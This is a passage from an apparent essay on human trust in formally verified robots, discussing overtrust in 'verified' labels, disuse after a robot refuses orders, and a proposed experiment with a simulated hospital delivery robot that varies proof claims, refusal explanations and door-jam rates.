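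This design is sensible because a proof of a misread argument is useless to the student. A student who has just written an argument can check an interpretation of it much more easily than most people can check a formula in temporal logic. The nurse has the same reason to ask how the robot interpreted her orders, and she would also need the answer in plain words.

### Overtrust and disuse

People may trust a "verified" product too much if they think the label covers all of it. A nurse might assume that a robot with a verified controller also has reliable sensors, or that it can cope with a jammed door even though its proof assumes that the door keeps reopening. People can trust machines too much even without such a label. Naderi and colleagues mention emergency-evacuation studies in which people under pressure sometimes followed unreliable robots.

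Experience may not correct the mistake in time. A verified robot can work perfectly for months and then fail the first time an assumption breaks. If that happens in one shift out of 200, about 78% of users will see no failure in their first 50 shifts. They will have good reason to grow more confident, but nothing they have seen will have prepared them for a broken assumption, such as a jammed door.

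Disuse can persist because a nurse who stops using the robot after it refuses an order never sees the deliveries it would have made successfully. The recovery in the firefighting game depended partly on players continuing to work with the robot. In Carreira and colleagues' survey, 54.5% of people said they would stop using a password manager that ignored their request for digits in a new password, a fairly minor fault. People may exaggerate such intentions, but a refusal at the wrong moment could plausibly make someone stop using the robot.

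Whether disuse or overtrust is the greater risk depends on the task. A nurse who needlessly carries meals herself loses time, perhaps on every shift, while a nurse who wrongly expects the robot to bring urgent medicine may put a patient in danger. Designers should probably worry more about disuse for routine deliveries and about overtrust for emergencies.

The remedies can be used together. A specific reason for a refusal can limit the nurse's doubts to the orders involved, and a suggestion of what the robot can still do would give her a reason to keep using it. For the label, Carreira and colleagues advise developers to describe the specific consequences of verification without overstating what it does. "This robot will reach every ward as long as the doors keep reopening" would follow that advice and include the assumption. Nobody has yet tested whether such a sentence changes what people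 do.

Many experiments on trust can't settle these questions because they treat higher trust as success. Webb and colleagues recognise this problem and discuss aiming for a "good enough" level of trust instead, but even that level depends on what the robot can do.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment would have to vary the proof, the explanation and the robot's actual performance independently to separate their effects. Participants could complete a series of deliveries in a simulated hospital, choosing each time whether to send the robot or carry the package by hand, with the same points as in the earlier example. The robot would have a genuine proof that it succeeds whenever the ward door reopens.

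| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Claim about the proof | None; "formally verified"; "formally verified to succeed as long as the ward door reopens" |
| Message after a refusal | A polite refusal; the orders that really conflict; two orders that don't conflict |
| How often the door jams | On 5% of deliveries; on 50% |

The robot fails only when the door jams, so the claim of verification is true in every version. Participants should send the robot when the door jams 5% of the time and carry the package themselves when it jams 50% of the time. If the bare label makes them send the robot more often in both cases, it has increased reliance without improving calibration. The longer claim would do better if participants who remember it carry the package themselves when they learn that builders are working on the door.

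The false explanation tests whether people use the content of a reason. After a refusal, each participant could change the orders and try again. If true and false reasons make participants equally willing to delegate again, they are responding to being given any reason at all. If true reasons also lead to more successful changes, participants are using the content of those reasons. The experimenters would need to tell participants afterwards that some of the reasons were false.

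They should also be free to stop using the robot after a refusal, which the firefighters were not. The number of packages they then carry by hand before trying the robot again would directly measure disuse. A trust questionnaire every few deliveries would show whether their reported trust matches their behaviour.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose one version of the claim raises the share of people who send the robot from 50% to 65%, and each person makes a single decision. Detecting this increase with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 170 people per version, or roughly 510 for all three. Testing whether a label raises reliance on the unreliable robot by 15 points more than on the reliable one would take about four times as many. Having each participant make several decisions would reduce these numbers and show whether the label's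 influence fades after people have watched the door jam a few times.
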